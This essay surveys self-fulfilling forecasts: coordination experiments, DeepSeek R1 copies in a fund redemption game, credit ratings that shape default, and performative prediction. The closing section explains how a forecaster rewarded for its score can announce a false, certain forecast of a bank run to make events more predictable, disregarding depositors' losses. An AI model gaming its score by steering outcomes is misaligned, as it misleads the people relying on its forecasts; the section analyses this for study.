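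In every group of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice fell to 1 within ten rounds. Most pairs who stayed together reached 7. One cautious person is enough to worsen the outcome for everyone, and a large group is more likely to contain one. Group size therefore matters much as it does in Harsanyi and Selten's calculation of risk.

Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter? Evidence from an Experimental Study of Bank Runs*, describe an earlier bank-run experiment they ran with Xu. It varied the share of depositors who must wait for waiting to pay better than withdrawing. Everyone waiting is always the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and it is also risk dominant if the required share is below 50%.

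When the required share was 50% or less, every group ended up at or near the outcome in which all depositors wait. When it was 80% or more, every group ended up in or near a full run. At 60% and 70%, the results varied widely between groups, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance was a good guide to what a particular group would do. Payoff dominance fails when waiting is risky enough. Risk dominance is right at the extremes, but it predicts a run as soon as the share passes 50%, and people did not reliably run until it reached 80%.

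The exact boundary may not carry over to real banks. Participants in Arifovic and Jiang's experiment earned about $14 for 50 paid rounds, or 28 cents a round, and people with their savings at risk might withdraw sooner. Repetition is a more serious difference. Someone who waits and loses in round 3 has 47 more rounds to earn the money back, and so risks little by finding out whether the others can be trusted, while a depositor may face only one run in a lifetime.

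### Private errors and public information

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels had groups of fifteen people decide whether to join a speculative attack. In some sessions everyone knew exactly how strong the target was, which in theory allows several outcomes. In others each person saw its strength with a small private error, which should leave only one. Almost everyone in both kinds of session used a cut-off for the target's strength, and outcomes were not clearly harder to predict under common information. People still needed a way to agree on a cut-off and found one, so the multiple outcomes that theory allows under common information mattered little in practice.

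Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, Strategic Uncertainty, and Information Structures in Coordination Games*, varied the precision of players' private signals. Van Damme and Carlsson's result predicts that players approach the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors in their signals shrink. The subjects in the experiment instead moved towards the efficient equilibrium. When asked what they expected others to do, subjects with precise signals were too optimistic and those with imprecise signals were too pessimistic.

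This is a direct problem for the argument behind the single threshold, which requires a person at the cut-off to treat every share of withdrawals as equally likely, however precise the signals are. If precise information also makes people trust one another more, private errors can lead people to use a threshold, as the theory predicts, but at a different point from the one it predicts. Small stakes could have contributed to the optimism, since people who wrongly trusted strangers lost only a few cents, but they cannot easily explain why optimism rose with precision.

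Private information can also weaken a public signal. *Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2018) summarises an experiment from *The power of sunspots*, by Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer. Two players each picked a number from 0 to 100 and lost money according to the squared distance between their choices. They lost nothing if they picked the same number, and 50 was the safest choice. Players who saw the same random number in public came to choose it, and highly correlated private signals had a similar effect. When players saw both public and private signals, some responded to the private one, and players no longer fully agreed on the public one.

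### When people follow a random forecast

Arifovic and Jiang had 18 groups of ten participants act as depositors and gave them public forecasts that contained no information. Before each round, everyone in a group saw the same message, which predicted either many withdrawals or few. For example, when waiting paid off only if at least 70% of depositors waited, the message said either that three or more people would withdraw or that three or fewer would. A random process chose each message, with an 80% chance of repeating the previous one. The instructions told participants that the forecasts could be wrong and that the experimenter knew no better than they did how many people would withdraw.

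| Share who must wait for waiting to pay | Average withdrawals after a forecast of few | Average withdrawals after a forecast of many |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 70%, the four groups that followed throughout | 0.4 to 2.1 | 7.8 to 8.5 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 8.8 |

At 20%, people almost never ran, and only 3% of their choices matched a forecast of many withdrawals. At 90%, they ran even when the forecast was reassuring. In between, four of the six groups switched between calm and panic for all 50 rounds, following the random messages.

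The other two groups followed the forecasts for the first 26 and 20 rounds, then withdrew regardless of the forecast. In both groups, too many people had earlier withdrawn during runs of calm forecasts for those forecasts to come true. People stopped relying on the forecasts after others had not followed them closely enough, and both groups settled on the safer outcome.

A forecast based on no information can therefore determine which outcome a group reaches, but in this experiment it did so only in the range where groups without a forecast had been unpredictable. Arifovic and Jiang conclude that officials should choose their words most carefully in a crisis.

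Before the paid rounds, the participants had some help from six practice rounds in which the experimenters fixed the number of withdrawals so that every forecast came true. In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, which gave the first direct evidence of sunspot equilibria, Duffy and Fisher (2005) had found that people need a common understanding of what the signal means. Arifovic and Jiang list three conditions from that study: the signal must have a plain meaning, everyone must see it, and people must have spent some time believing it was linked to the outcome.

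People seem to need less training to use a signal the closer it comes to naming the action to take. Marimon, Spear and Sunder (1993) used a coloured square that blinked on the screen and had no stated connection to prices. Their subjects responded to it only after a training period in which the colours accompanied a real, hidden change in the economy, and the resulting price swings were smaller than in training and tended to fade. Duffy and Fisher's announcements forecast the market price, and people came to follow them. In Fehr and colleagues' game, the signal was a number that players could choose, and they needed no training. A published forecast should therefore be easier for people to use than an arbitrary signal such as a lamp on the town hall.

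The signal can have less influence when people have other information. Duffy and Fisher ran some markets as sealed calls, in which traders submit orders and a single price clears them all, and others as double auctions, in which traders see bids and offers as they arrive. Sunspot announcements determined the outcome in every call market but in fewer than half of the double auctions, where traders had less need of them because they could see what others were offering.

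### Following a signal to a worse outcome

Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna used an economy much like the bank with three self-consistent forecasts. People forecast the average number of workers that other firms would hire. Each firm is more productive when the others hire more, and at the wage in the experiment its best choice is to hire a number of workers equal to the square of its productivity. Productivity is 2.5 if the others hire 11.5 workers or fewer, 4 if they hire 13 or more, and rises in a straight line in between. The self-consistent forecasts are 6.25, 12.54 and 16 workers.

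The middle self-fulfilling forecast is unstable. A forecast of 12 implies a productivity of 3, so firms hire only 9 workers, while a forecast of 13 leads them to hire 16. In some sessions people appeared to settle on the low forecast or the high one. In many others they switched between the two, following random public messages that forecast low or high employment.

A firm earns a profit of about 3.1 at the low forecast and 8 at the high one, so by following the messages, people periodically gave up more than half of what they could have earned. They did this even when they were paid according to profits. In a second treatment, they were paid for accurate forecasts, which made the two outcomes equally attractive, and they matched the messages more precisely.

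Two other experiments that Arifovic and colleagues describe suggest that people resist signals that cost them money. In a two-action game, Beugnot and colleagues (2012) found that people reached the better equilibrium without a signal. Adding a signal led to mismatched choices, but never to agreement on the worse equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) used a game like Aumann's two drivers at a bridge, with private recommendations from a third party. People followed the recommendations if they came from a correlated equilibrium that paid better than the Nash equilibria.

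The difference may lie in how sure people were of reaching the better outcome. Beugnot's players could reach it without a signal, as could Arifovic and Jiang's depositors when only 20% had to wait, and neither group followed a signal to the worse outcome. In the experiments where people followed such a signal, they had either practised with it or had good reason to doubt one another. None of these studies used real forecasters with reputations to protect, and participants could not choose which forecaster to believe. These experiments therefore cannot test how long the public would keep following a newspaper whose forecasts made people poorer.

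### Language models in a fund redemption game

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, replaced human investors with artificial ones in a model similar to a bank run. A mutual fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can redeem their shares early. Redeeming earns 1. Staying earns

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments and W is the number of people who redeem. The 1.25 reflects the discount at which the fund has to sell assets to pay them.

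If θ is 0.6, an investor who stays earns 1.20 if nobody redeems and about 0.79 if the other 29 investors all redeem. Staying and redeeming earn the same if 20 redeem. Whatever the others do, redeeming is best if θ is below 0.5, and staying is best if it is above about 0.77. Between those values there are two equilibria: all 30 redeem, or all 30 stay.

Each of the 30 investors in the experiment was a separate call to DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Every call used the same instructions, with the setting for random variation at zero. Where only one choice was right, all the copies made it. In the middle range, some redeemed and some stayed.

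Anand and colleagues used a second language model to categorize the copies' written reasoning at a θ of 0.55. Copies that predicted the others would choose the efficient outcome stayed. Copies redeemed if they predicted a retreat to the safe outcome, treated both actions as equally likely, or planned for the worst case without forming any belief. In a version of the game in which the fund might default, the copies' break-even points were almost identical to the correct ones, so the copies could do the calculation. But their instructions didn't determine what they should expect of one another, and tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to produce different answers.

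The instructions described the other participants only as "active investors" and did not say that they were copies of the same model. The experiment therefore measures how far copies agree without trying to use their similarity. Copies that knew about it might coordinate more easily, since each could reason that the others would probably reach the same conclusion, but the experiment did not test this.

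A private signal made the copies far more consistent. When each received its own estimate of θ, along with a description of how the errors arose, every copy concluded that the others would follow a cut-off. Their choices stayed close to the global-games threshold, which is about 0.57 here, at both levels of precision that Anand and colleagues tried. When θ was 0.55 and errors ranged up to 0.05, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed, because their signals differed and not because their reasoning did. (The theory predicts 21 or 22 redemptions on average, though a single draw of 30 signals can easily miss by a few.)

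Anand and colleagues regard the disagreement in the first experiment as evidence that the model was reasoning strategically rather than reciting a solution from its training data. That inference is weak, because textbooks contain several standard approaches to such a game, and the copies could have recalled different ones. The agreement in the second experiment is even easier to explain by recall, since some copies called the problem a global game. Anand and colleagues themselves expect more disagreement if the instructions leave out the description of the signals.

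Wording affected the model's choices, as it does people's. When the researchers removed all mention of funds and shares and called the actions A and B, more copies expected the efficient outcome and fewer took the safe action. Describing the same situation in everyday language, without equations, made little difference.

### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

The same study tested Q-learning, a much simpler program. It keeps a running estimate of what each action earns at each level of θ, usually picks the action with the higher estimate, and then moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. Thirty of these programs played 500,000 rounds together. Unlike the language models, they always coordinated, redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and staying when it was higher. They reached this outcome, which is the risk-dominant one, without representing the other players.

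Their behaviour changed when the fund could default. In this version θ is the chance that the fund's investments succeed. If nobody redeems, staying pays 2 when they succeed, whatever θ is, and nothing when they fail:

| θ = 0.8, nobody redeems | Payoff from staying | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Investments succeed | 2 | 80% |
| Investments fail | 0 | 20% |

The average is still 1.6, above the 1 from redeeming. But five failures in a row are enough to lower a program's estimate for staying from 1.6 to 0.94. The program then usually redeems, and because it rarely tries staying again, it seldom corrects the estimate. Each program that redeems also makes staying less profitable for the others. Anand and colleagues found that these programs mostly redeemed up to a θ of about 0.85, even where staying was best regardless of what anyone else did. The language models compared averages and behaved almost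 exactly as they had before.

### Whether the models stand in for people

Anand and colleagues did not run their game with human subjects, but other experiments allow a rough comparison. With no signal and two equilibria, groups of people varied widely from one another, while copies of R1 varied within a single group. People played many rounds and could adjust to what others did, whereas each copy made only one decision. The contrast is sharper with private signals. R1 stayed near the threshold that the theory predicts when its signals were very precise, while Szkup and Trevino's subjects moved away from it towards the efficient outcome.

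Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, compared models and people in many kinds of strategic games, not only coordination games. They generated 883,320 new games, picked 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. To predict people's choices, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the same games. When they instructed copies of the model to reason to different depths, in proportions fitted to earlier human data, it gave the actions people took 1.54 times as much probability as it did without those instructions. The instructed version also outperformed the games' Nash equilibria by a factor of 1.38.

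A language model given no special instructions is therefore a poor guide to what a crowd of people will settle on, though a suitably instructed one can be a better guide than equilibrium theory. R1 and GPT-4o are both well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may choose differently. The models also had no money at stake, and neither experiment gave them a lasting interest in which outcome occurred.

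## Credit ratings that help cause or prevent the default they predict

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) are real forecasters with reputations to protect. They grade firms and governments by how likely those borrowers are to default, or fail to pay what they owe. A grade can also affect whether the borrower defaults, and the agencies know this. *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments* (Goldstein and Huang, 2020) quotes a Moody's document that lists "the effect of the rating action on the issuer" among the things the agency's analysts consider.

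### How a downgrade can lead to default

Investors usually want a higher interest rate from a borrower with a lower rating. Some contracts also contain rating triggers, clauses that raise the interest rate or demand early repayment or collateral after a downgrade. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso 2011, a draft of an article published in 2013) reports that 87.5% of firms in a 2002 Moody's survey reported such clauses. Rules also prevent many investors from holding low-rated debt. *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Boot and Milbourn 2002) notes that US regulations have barred various financial institutions from holding speculative bonds since as early as 1936, and that pension funds often have similar rules of their own.

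Triggers can act quickly. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the three largest agencies downgraded the insurer American International Group (AIG), which had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities. Under AIG's contracts, the downgrades entitled its trading partners to more than $10 billion in extra collateral. AIG could not raise the money, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. The downgrades help explain the timing of the rescue, but AIG had already lost heavily on mortgages, and lenders were lending less to financial firms in general.

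### One firm with two accurate ratings

Suppose a firm owes $100 million. Its earnings this year are equally likely to be any amount from $3 million to $53 million, and the firm defaults if they don't cover its interest. An A rating means the chance of default is below 5%, and a B rating means it is 5% or more. All the numbers are invented.

If the agency gives the firm an A, the firm borrows at 4%, owes $4 million in interest and defaults with probability 2%. If the agency gives it a B, the firm borrows at 9%, owes $9 million in interest and defaults with probability 12%. Both ratings are accurate. Both interest rates are fair, because if lenders recover 60 cents on the dollar after a default, they earn an average of 3.1% either way.

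The next table moves the whole range of earnings up or down and keeps the interest rates the same.

| Lowest possible earnings | Chance of default with an A | Chance of default with a B | Accurate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | 0% | 4% | A |
| $3 million | 2% | 12% | A or B |
| $2 million | 4% | 14% | A or B |
| $1 million | 6% | 16% | B |

If earnings fall by $1 million, an A-rated firm becomes slightly riskier and keeps its A. If they fall by another $1 million, an A is no longer accurate, the agency has to give a B, and the chance of default jumps from 4% to 16%. The firm may keep its B even after earnings return to their original level, because a B is also accurate at that level.

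Manso's model has the same structure, but with many grades and with shareholders who decide when to default. A lower rating raises the interest the firm pays, so shareholders default sooner, which makes the lower rating accurate. Because lower ratings and earlier default reinforce each other, Milgrom and Roberts's theorem implies that there is a most lenient equilibrium and a harshest one, which Manso calls the soft-rating-agency and tough-rating-agency equilibria. In his numerical example, bankruptcy destroys a fifth of a firm's assets. The expected cost of bankruptcy is close to zero in the lenient equilibrium and about 10% of the firm's value in the harsh one.

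That example assumes that cash flows tend to return to a normal level. If they instead rise and fall by random percentages with no such tendency, the model has only one equilibrium. So triggers alone do not guarantee that a firm has two accurate ratings.

When there are several equilibria, a small shock can remove the lenient one, as in the last row of the table. The firm may then fall several grades at once or default immediately. S&P called this a "credit-cliff dynamic" in a report of December 2001, days after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had several rating triggers. S&P typically left triggers out of its ratings, explaining in the report that "[t]o lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". But in 2004 it republished the report with a correction saying that ratings could reflect triggers.

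Moody's announced in 2002 that it would test whether firms could survive if all their triggers went off. Manso objects that this favours the harsh equilibrium. The firm in the example fails this test, since its chance of default is 12% when it pays the higher interest rate. But that is no reason to give it a B, because the test measures what would happen after a downgrade that the agency need not make.

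### Two agencies and one contract

Now suppose two agencies rate the firm, and each wants to be more accurate than the other. The firm's contract has to specify which rating counts if the agencies disagree.

If the contract uses the lower rating, two A ratings cannot last. An agency that switches to a B raises the firm's interest to $9 million and its chance of default to 12%, which makes the B right and the rival's A wrong. If the contract uses the higher rating, two B ratings cannot last, because an agency that switches to an A makes the A right and the rival's B wrong. If the contract uses the average, a split rating means interest of $6.5 million and a 7% chance of default, so the B is again right.

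Competition between equally well-informed agencies can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on which rating the loan contract uses to set the interest. Manso cites a hand check of 50 contracts, of which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. He also gives conditions under which immediate default is the only equilibrium when the interest depends on both ratings.

### Why investors follow a rating that tells them nothing new

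Manso's model assumes that a borrower's interest payments depend on its rating. Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006), in the final version of Boot and Milbourn's paper, explain why investors might choose to follow a rating. They argue that a rating can be a focal point even if the agency knows no more than the market.

This example of their model uses invented numbers. Every firm borrows 100. Three-quarters of firms can choose between a safe project that pays 155 for certain and a risky one that pays 165 with probability 80% and otherwise nothing. The other quarter have only the risky project. Lenders can't tell the firms apart or see which project a firm chooses.

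If lenders expect firms with a choice to pick the safe project, they expect repayment 95% of the time and ask for a repayment of 105.3. If they expect every firm to pick the risky one, they ask for 125.

| Repayment due | Average profit from the safe project | Average profit from the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 105.3 | 49.7 | 47.8 |
| 125 | 30 | 32 |

Either expectation is correct if lenders hold it. Expensive debt makes the gamble more attractive because a firm whose project fails repays nothing.

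Suppose that pension funds lend only to firms with a good rating, and trust the rating when they set their price. If they supply 51% of the money at 105.3 and everyone else charges 125, the average repayment is just under 115, the point at which the two projects are equally profitable. The firm then chooses the safe project whatever the other lenders expect. The other lenders can work this out, so they charge 105.3 too. A rule that covers about half the money lent is therefore enough to make the good rating accurate. A bad rating has a weaker effect in this model. It keeps the pension funds away but leaves the remaining lenders without guidance, so either outcome is still possible.

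The pension funds also need a reason to believe the agency, and Boot and Milbourn find one in the credit watch, a public notice that a rating is under review. S&P, for example, put British Telecom's AA+ rating on watch in April 2000 and cut it to A that August. During a review, the firm can informally promise to reduce its risk in return for the agency holding off on a downgrade. Bannier and Hirsch (2010), in *The economic function of credit rating agencies*, examined Moody's ratings from 1982 to 2004 and found that reviews seem to work this way for weak borrowers. For strong borrowers, Moody's used reviews mainly to improve the information it gave investors.

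Boot and Milbourn see a limit to this power. Ratings are most useful when investors disagree about a firm, but if they disagree too much, the agency may be unable to get them to agree. The model also assumes that the agency wants the safe outcome.

### Governments that need to renew their loans

A rating agency can also make several outcomes possible and then help determine which one occurs. In a global game, small errors in investors' private information leave only one possible outcome unless public information is too precise, and a rating is public information. Carlson and Hale (2006), in *Rating Agencies and Sovereign Debt Rollover*, apply this to a government whose investors must decide whether to renew their loans. Under the condition in their earlier draft, *Courage to Capital?* (2005), if the agency's information is as precise as everything the public already knew, investors' private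 information must be four times as precise as it would need to be without the rating to guarantee a single outcome.

Carlson and Hale's agency publishes what it learns. Holden, Natvik and Vigier (2016), in *Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises*, study an agency that foresees the effect of its rating and wants only to be right. A government defaults if the share of investors who refuse to renew its short-term debt is larger than the share its reserves cover. Each investor has a private estimate of the reserves and renews if the chance of repayment seems to be above a threshold λ, which is high when investors badly need cash. Without an agency, the government defaults if its reserves cover less than a share λ of the debt.

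When cash is short, only investors with encouraging private estimates consider renewing. A bad rating surprises these investors more than a good one does, so it changes more decisions and is more likely to come true. An agency that wants to be right therefore gives more bad ratings. By the same reasoning, it gives more good ratings when cash is plentiful.

The table shows the model's solutions when investors' errors can be as large as twice the debt and the agency's can be as large as the debt. The middle columns show the reserves a government needs to avoid default.

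| | No agency | After a good rating | After a bad rating | Agency gives a bad rating if its estimate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash is short (λ = 0.75) | 75% | 64% | 93% | 79% |
| Cash is plentiful (λ = 0.25) | 25% | 7% | 36% | 21% |

Overall, the agency makes default more common when it is already likely and less common when it is unlikely. It has no bias for or against governments. This could explain why ratings look generous in a boom and harsh in a crisis, although agencies that misjudged both would produce similar ratings.

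Holden and colleagues also consider an agency that knows a government's reserves exactly. If the reserves cover part of the debt but not all of it, the rating alone can decide whether the government defaults. The agency's rating then proves correct wherever it sets its cut-off between 0 and 100%, so wanting to be accurate gives it no reason to prefer a lenient cut-off to a harsh one.

### Separating the rating from the news

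A downgrade usually comes with bad news, so a later default does not show that the downgrade did any harm. In their 2005 draft, Carlson and Hale report that governments tend to be downgraded after investors have started demanding higher interest, and that public economic data explain over 90% of the differences between governments' ratings. Economists disagree about whether agencies worsened the Asian crisis of the late 1990s by cutting ratings too far.

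The same dispute arose in the euro area. On 27 April 2010, S&P cut Greece's rating three notches, to below investment grade. In a joint letter on 6 May, Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy complained that an agency had downgraded Greece before anyone knew the size of its rescue package, and questioned the agencies' "role in propagating crises". Investors effectively stopped lending to Greece, Ireland and Portugal in 2010 and 2011. But all three governments also had serious financial problems, so we cannot use these cases to separate the effect of the ratings from that of the problems.

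Almeida, Cunha and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings*, used government downgrades to estimate how a lower rating affects a company. Agencies rarely rate a company above its own government, so when they downgrade the government, they often downgrade companies at this "sovereign ceiling" too, even if those companies' prospects are no worse than those of similar companies just below it. The study compared 73 companies at the ceiling with matched companies below it. In the year of the government's downgrade, investment fell from 26.6% to 17.7% of capital at the companies at the ceiling, and by 2.6 percentage points at the matched companies. The main estimate of the ceiling's effect, which adjusts for remaining differences between the groups, is 8.9 points. The companies at the ceiling also had to pay more to borrow.

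Banks at the ceiling pass the effect on to their customers. Adelino and Ferreira (2014) found that these banks cut lending and raised interest rates more than similar banks below the ceiling. They did so for foreign borrowers too, so weak demand at home is an unlikely explanation.

Changes in agencies' methods and in financial rules provide further tests, because they alter a rating without any news about the borrower. In April 1982 Moody's divided its grades more finely, so that an A became an A1, A2 or A3. Bond prices moved in the direction of the new label. Boot and Milbourn report that a better label raised the value of a firm's debt and lowered the value of its shares, but did not significantly affect the firm's total value. This is some evidence against large effects on bankruptcy, which would change the firm's total value, but the 1982 changes were much smaller than a drop of several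 grades.

Agencies' moods also affect their ratings. Wang and Weitzner (2024) measured agencies' optimism by comparing their forecasts of credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, with the consensus. Optimistic agencies gave higher ratings, although their forecasts did not predict spreads. Firms then paid less to borrow, took on more debt and invested more. Agencies also became more optimistic when their head economists' homes rose in value. This resembles a sunspot, except that the investors who bought the bonds later earned poor returns. The optimism affected firms' behavior but proved wrong, so it is better evidence that agencies can mislead markets than that they choose between accurate forecasts.

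Loans with explicit rating triggers are hard to use as a test because firms choose whether to take them. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) points out that firms may choose them because they have good inside information or are too optimistic, and that such firms suffer fewer downgrades than others. A simple comparison could therefore make triggers look harmless. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem. In *Credit Ratings and Investments* (2023), Bayona, Peia and Vlahu found that when investors' choices affected the firm, ratings worked mainly by changing what investors believed about one another rather than about the firm.

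Together these studies provide strong evidence that ratings affect borrowing costs and investment. They do not measure how much a rating changes the chance of default, which determines whether two different ratings could each be accurate if issued. If a B raised the example firm's chance of default from 2% to only 4%, only an A would be accurate, and a B would be a harmful mistake.

### Whether to give the milder rating

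If two ratings would both be accurate, Manso thinks the agency should give the higher one, because fewer firms go bankrupt and investors are no worse informed. He suggests that each borrower pay the agency a small fee for as long as the borrower survives. An agency that cares mostly about its record would still put accuracy first, but the fee would give it a reason to prefer an A when an A and a B are equally accurate. On this view, the usual practice of charging borrowers for ratings has an advantage that its critics overlook.

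Those critics worry that the fee is not small. Manso cites evidence that agencies give more weight to reputation than to fees when they rate corporate bonds, but also evidence that they favoured large issuers of mortgage securities. Another version of *Credit Ratings and Investments* reports that Moody's, S&P and other major agencies later paid more than $1 billion to settle claims over inflated ratings of such securities.

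Goldstein and Huang show that generous ratings can do harm even when investors understand the agency's motives. In one example, a firm is worth 60 if it closes now, but it can instead try a project that pays 300 with probability 10%, which is worth only 30 on average. If a poor rating means the firm would owe 320, its owners can gain nothing from the project, so they close the firm. If a good rating reduces the debt to 120, they gain 18 on average by trying the project. Goldstein and Huang call this gambling for resurrection. In their model, cheap credit also leads some healthier firms to switch from risky projects to safe ones, as in Boot and Milbourn's. The agency's overall effect can be good or bad, and is more likely to be bad when the risky project has a large possible payoff.

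Manso recommends the milder rating only if it is accurate. In Goldstein and Huang's model, the good rating is inaccurate for the firms that gamble, so their result does not directly refute him. But it casts doubt on his assumption that a firm's cash flows stay the same whatever its rating. Manso concedes that if owners can change their investments, the harsh equilibrium may sometimes be better. His advice is therefore most convincing for firms that would run their business the same way under either rating, and least convincing for firms close to failure.

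Inflated ratings are also hard for outsiders to detect. Suppose an A is meant for firms with a default probability of at most 5%. An agency gives an A to 80 firms that then default with probability 2%, and to 20 weaker firms that then default with probability 6% and should have a B. On average, 2.8% of the hundred firms default, which is well below 5%. An investor who looks only at the overall default rate can't tell this agency from one that gives an A only when it is accurate.

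Investors who suspect a bias will discount good ratings, just as depositors discount a newspaper that reassures them about every bank. *An Equilibrium Theory of Credit Rating* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2014) presents an earlier version of their model, in which a bias in favour of borrowers increases defaults. An agency that wants to prevent defaults by choosing the milder rating therefore has to convince investors that it would still give a B whenever an A would be wrong.

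## What a trained predictor inherits from its score, data and first guess

Analysts at a rating agency can discuss which of two accurate ratings to give, but a machine-learning model's forecast depends on how it was trained. Its developers choose a score and a set of data, and training adjusts the model from some starting point until it scores well. The score, data and starting point can each determine which self-consistent forecast the model makes, or whether its forecast is self-consistent at all.

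The forecast a model learns to make depends partly on whether training rewards it for raising its score by influencing events. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, distinguishes two targets. A forecast is performatively optimal if no other forecast would score higher when each is scored on the outcomes it produces. It is performatively stable if no other forecast would score higher on the outcomes that the original forecast produces. In general, neither property implies the other.

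### A predictor rewarded for its influence

Developers often train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when the forecaster reports the true probability, provided that the report does not affect the event. One such rule is the quadratic score. If a forecaster announces p and the true probability is q, its expected score is

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The first two terms measure how predictable the event is. They add up to 1 if the outcome is certain and to 0.5 if the odds are even. The last term is a penalty for error. A forecaster with no influence over q can raise its score only by reducing the penalty, which it does by reporting q. At the bank, q is f(p), so a forecaster can also raise its score by making the event more predictable.

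| Announced probability of a run | True probability | Predictability | Penalty for error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

The performatively optimal forecast is that a run is certain, which is false, because if the newspaper's AI published it in a hundred towns, only about 95 banks would suffer runs. The AI's highest possible score on the calm side is 0.844, which it gets by announcing 0.03. It forecasts a run only because, for this particular f, frightened depositors are slightly more predictable than calm ones. The depositors' losses don't affect its score.

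This score barely penalizes small errors. If the AI raises its forecast from 0.9 to 0.91, the true chance of a run rises to 0.906. The error worsens the score by about 0.00003, while the extra predictability improves it by about 0.01. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text, penalizes false certainty without limit, which stops the AI from announcing 1. But the AI then scores best by forecasting about 0.973, which makes the true chance 0.937.

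Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule (one for which the true probability is the only best report when the report doesn't affect the outcome), the forecast with the highest expected score can be inaccurate, even if people react weakly and only one forecast is self-consistent. Suppose that announcing a probability p makes the event's true chance f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, so that only 0.6 is self-consistent. Under the quadratic score, announcing 0.6 earns 0.52 on average, while announcing 1 earns 0.60, although the true chance is then 0.8. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a wide class of smooth functions, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly accurate.

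For an event with two outcomes, developers can make the error as small as they like by choosing a different scoring rule. The rule must keep the reward for predictability small compared with the penalty for error at every forecast, which it does by raising the stakes exponentially as the forecast rises. It can then penalize a mistake near 2/3 vastly more than the same mistake near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other. They prove that every rule with the same accuracy has a similar defect, and they warn that a model trained this way may forecast badly where the stakes are low.

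These rules also favour forecasts at one end of the scale. If the stakes rise with the announced chance of a run, the AI's best report is close to 0.9, the highest self-consistent forecast. If they fall as that chance rises, its best report is close to 0.1. Developers who adopted such a rule only to make the AI accurate would therefore also be choosing whether a run is likely.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction map of a given strength. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the quadratic score with five outcomes and random linear reaction maps, and found the best report in 948 cases. The reported and true probabilities were 0.100 apart on average, about the distance produced by overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases. Because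 the maps were arbitrary, these figures show that large errors are easy to produce, but not how large errors would be in practice.

If the AI could announce only self-consistent forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9 would tie for the highest expected quadratic score and 0.6 would score lower. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a self-consistent forecast lying between others is never the best one under a strictly proper score, because these scores reward predictability and at least one of the outer forecasts makes the event more predictable. The result doesn't depend on 0.6 being unstable. If a reaction map had five self-consistent forecasts, people who learned gradually could settle on the middle one, but a score-maximising predictor would never choose it.

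### A predictor fitted to outcomes it takes as given

Supervised learning does not reward influence in this way, because developers fit the model to recorded outcomes and treat those outcomes as fixed. If the new model changes how people behave, the developers collect new data and fit the model again, which is called retraining.

Each round of retraining finds the forecast that would have scored best on the outcomes that the last forecast produced. If the AI announced p, runs happened with probability f(p), so under any strictly proper score the best new forecast is f(p). Retraining is therefore the repeated revision described at the start, in which first guesses below 0.6 lead to 0.1 and those above it lead to 0.9. Both forecasts are performatively stable, because a probability forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent. Which one retraining reaches now depends on the first guess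 and not on the choice of score.

Most modern models learn in small steps. At each step, a program calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which changing the forecast would raise the score. A stop-gradient is an instruction to leave part of that calculation out. Here it leaves out the effect of the forecast on the event. For the quadratic score, the gradient is

4(f(p) − p) with the stop-gradient, and

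4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2) × (slope of f at p) without it.

| Current forecast | Gradient with the stop-gradient | Gradient without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 0.3 | −0.22 | −1.02 |
| 0.55 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | +1.02 |

The first formula is the E-stability equation multiplied by four, so training with a stop-gradient moves the forecast along the same path as people gradually correcting their errors. The second formula adds a pull towards whichever extreme is nearer. From a first guess of 0.55, training with the stop-gradient lowers the forecast to 0.1, while training without it raises the forecast to 1. Without the stop-gradient, the first guess still affects the result if the model learns in small steps, because guesses below about 0.52 lead to 0.03 instead of 1.

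Fitting forecasts to recorded outcomes has the effect of a stop-gradient even if developers don't write one, because the program cannot calculate how depositors would have reacted to a different forecast. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out different forecasts and training strengthens the ones that score well, which rewards influence over outcomes if the forecasts are public. Two models with the same score and first guess can therefore end up making opposite forecasts because their developers used different training methods.

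Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that performatively optimal models are also harder to find. Developers can check that a forecast is stable using only the outcomes that followed it, but to check that it is optimal, they have to know how people would react to every other forecast. An AI that had only published forecasts near 0.1 would have no data showing that it could score higher by forecasting a run with certainty.

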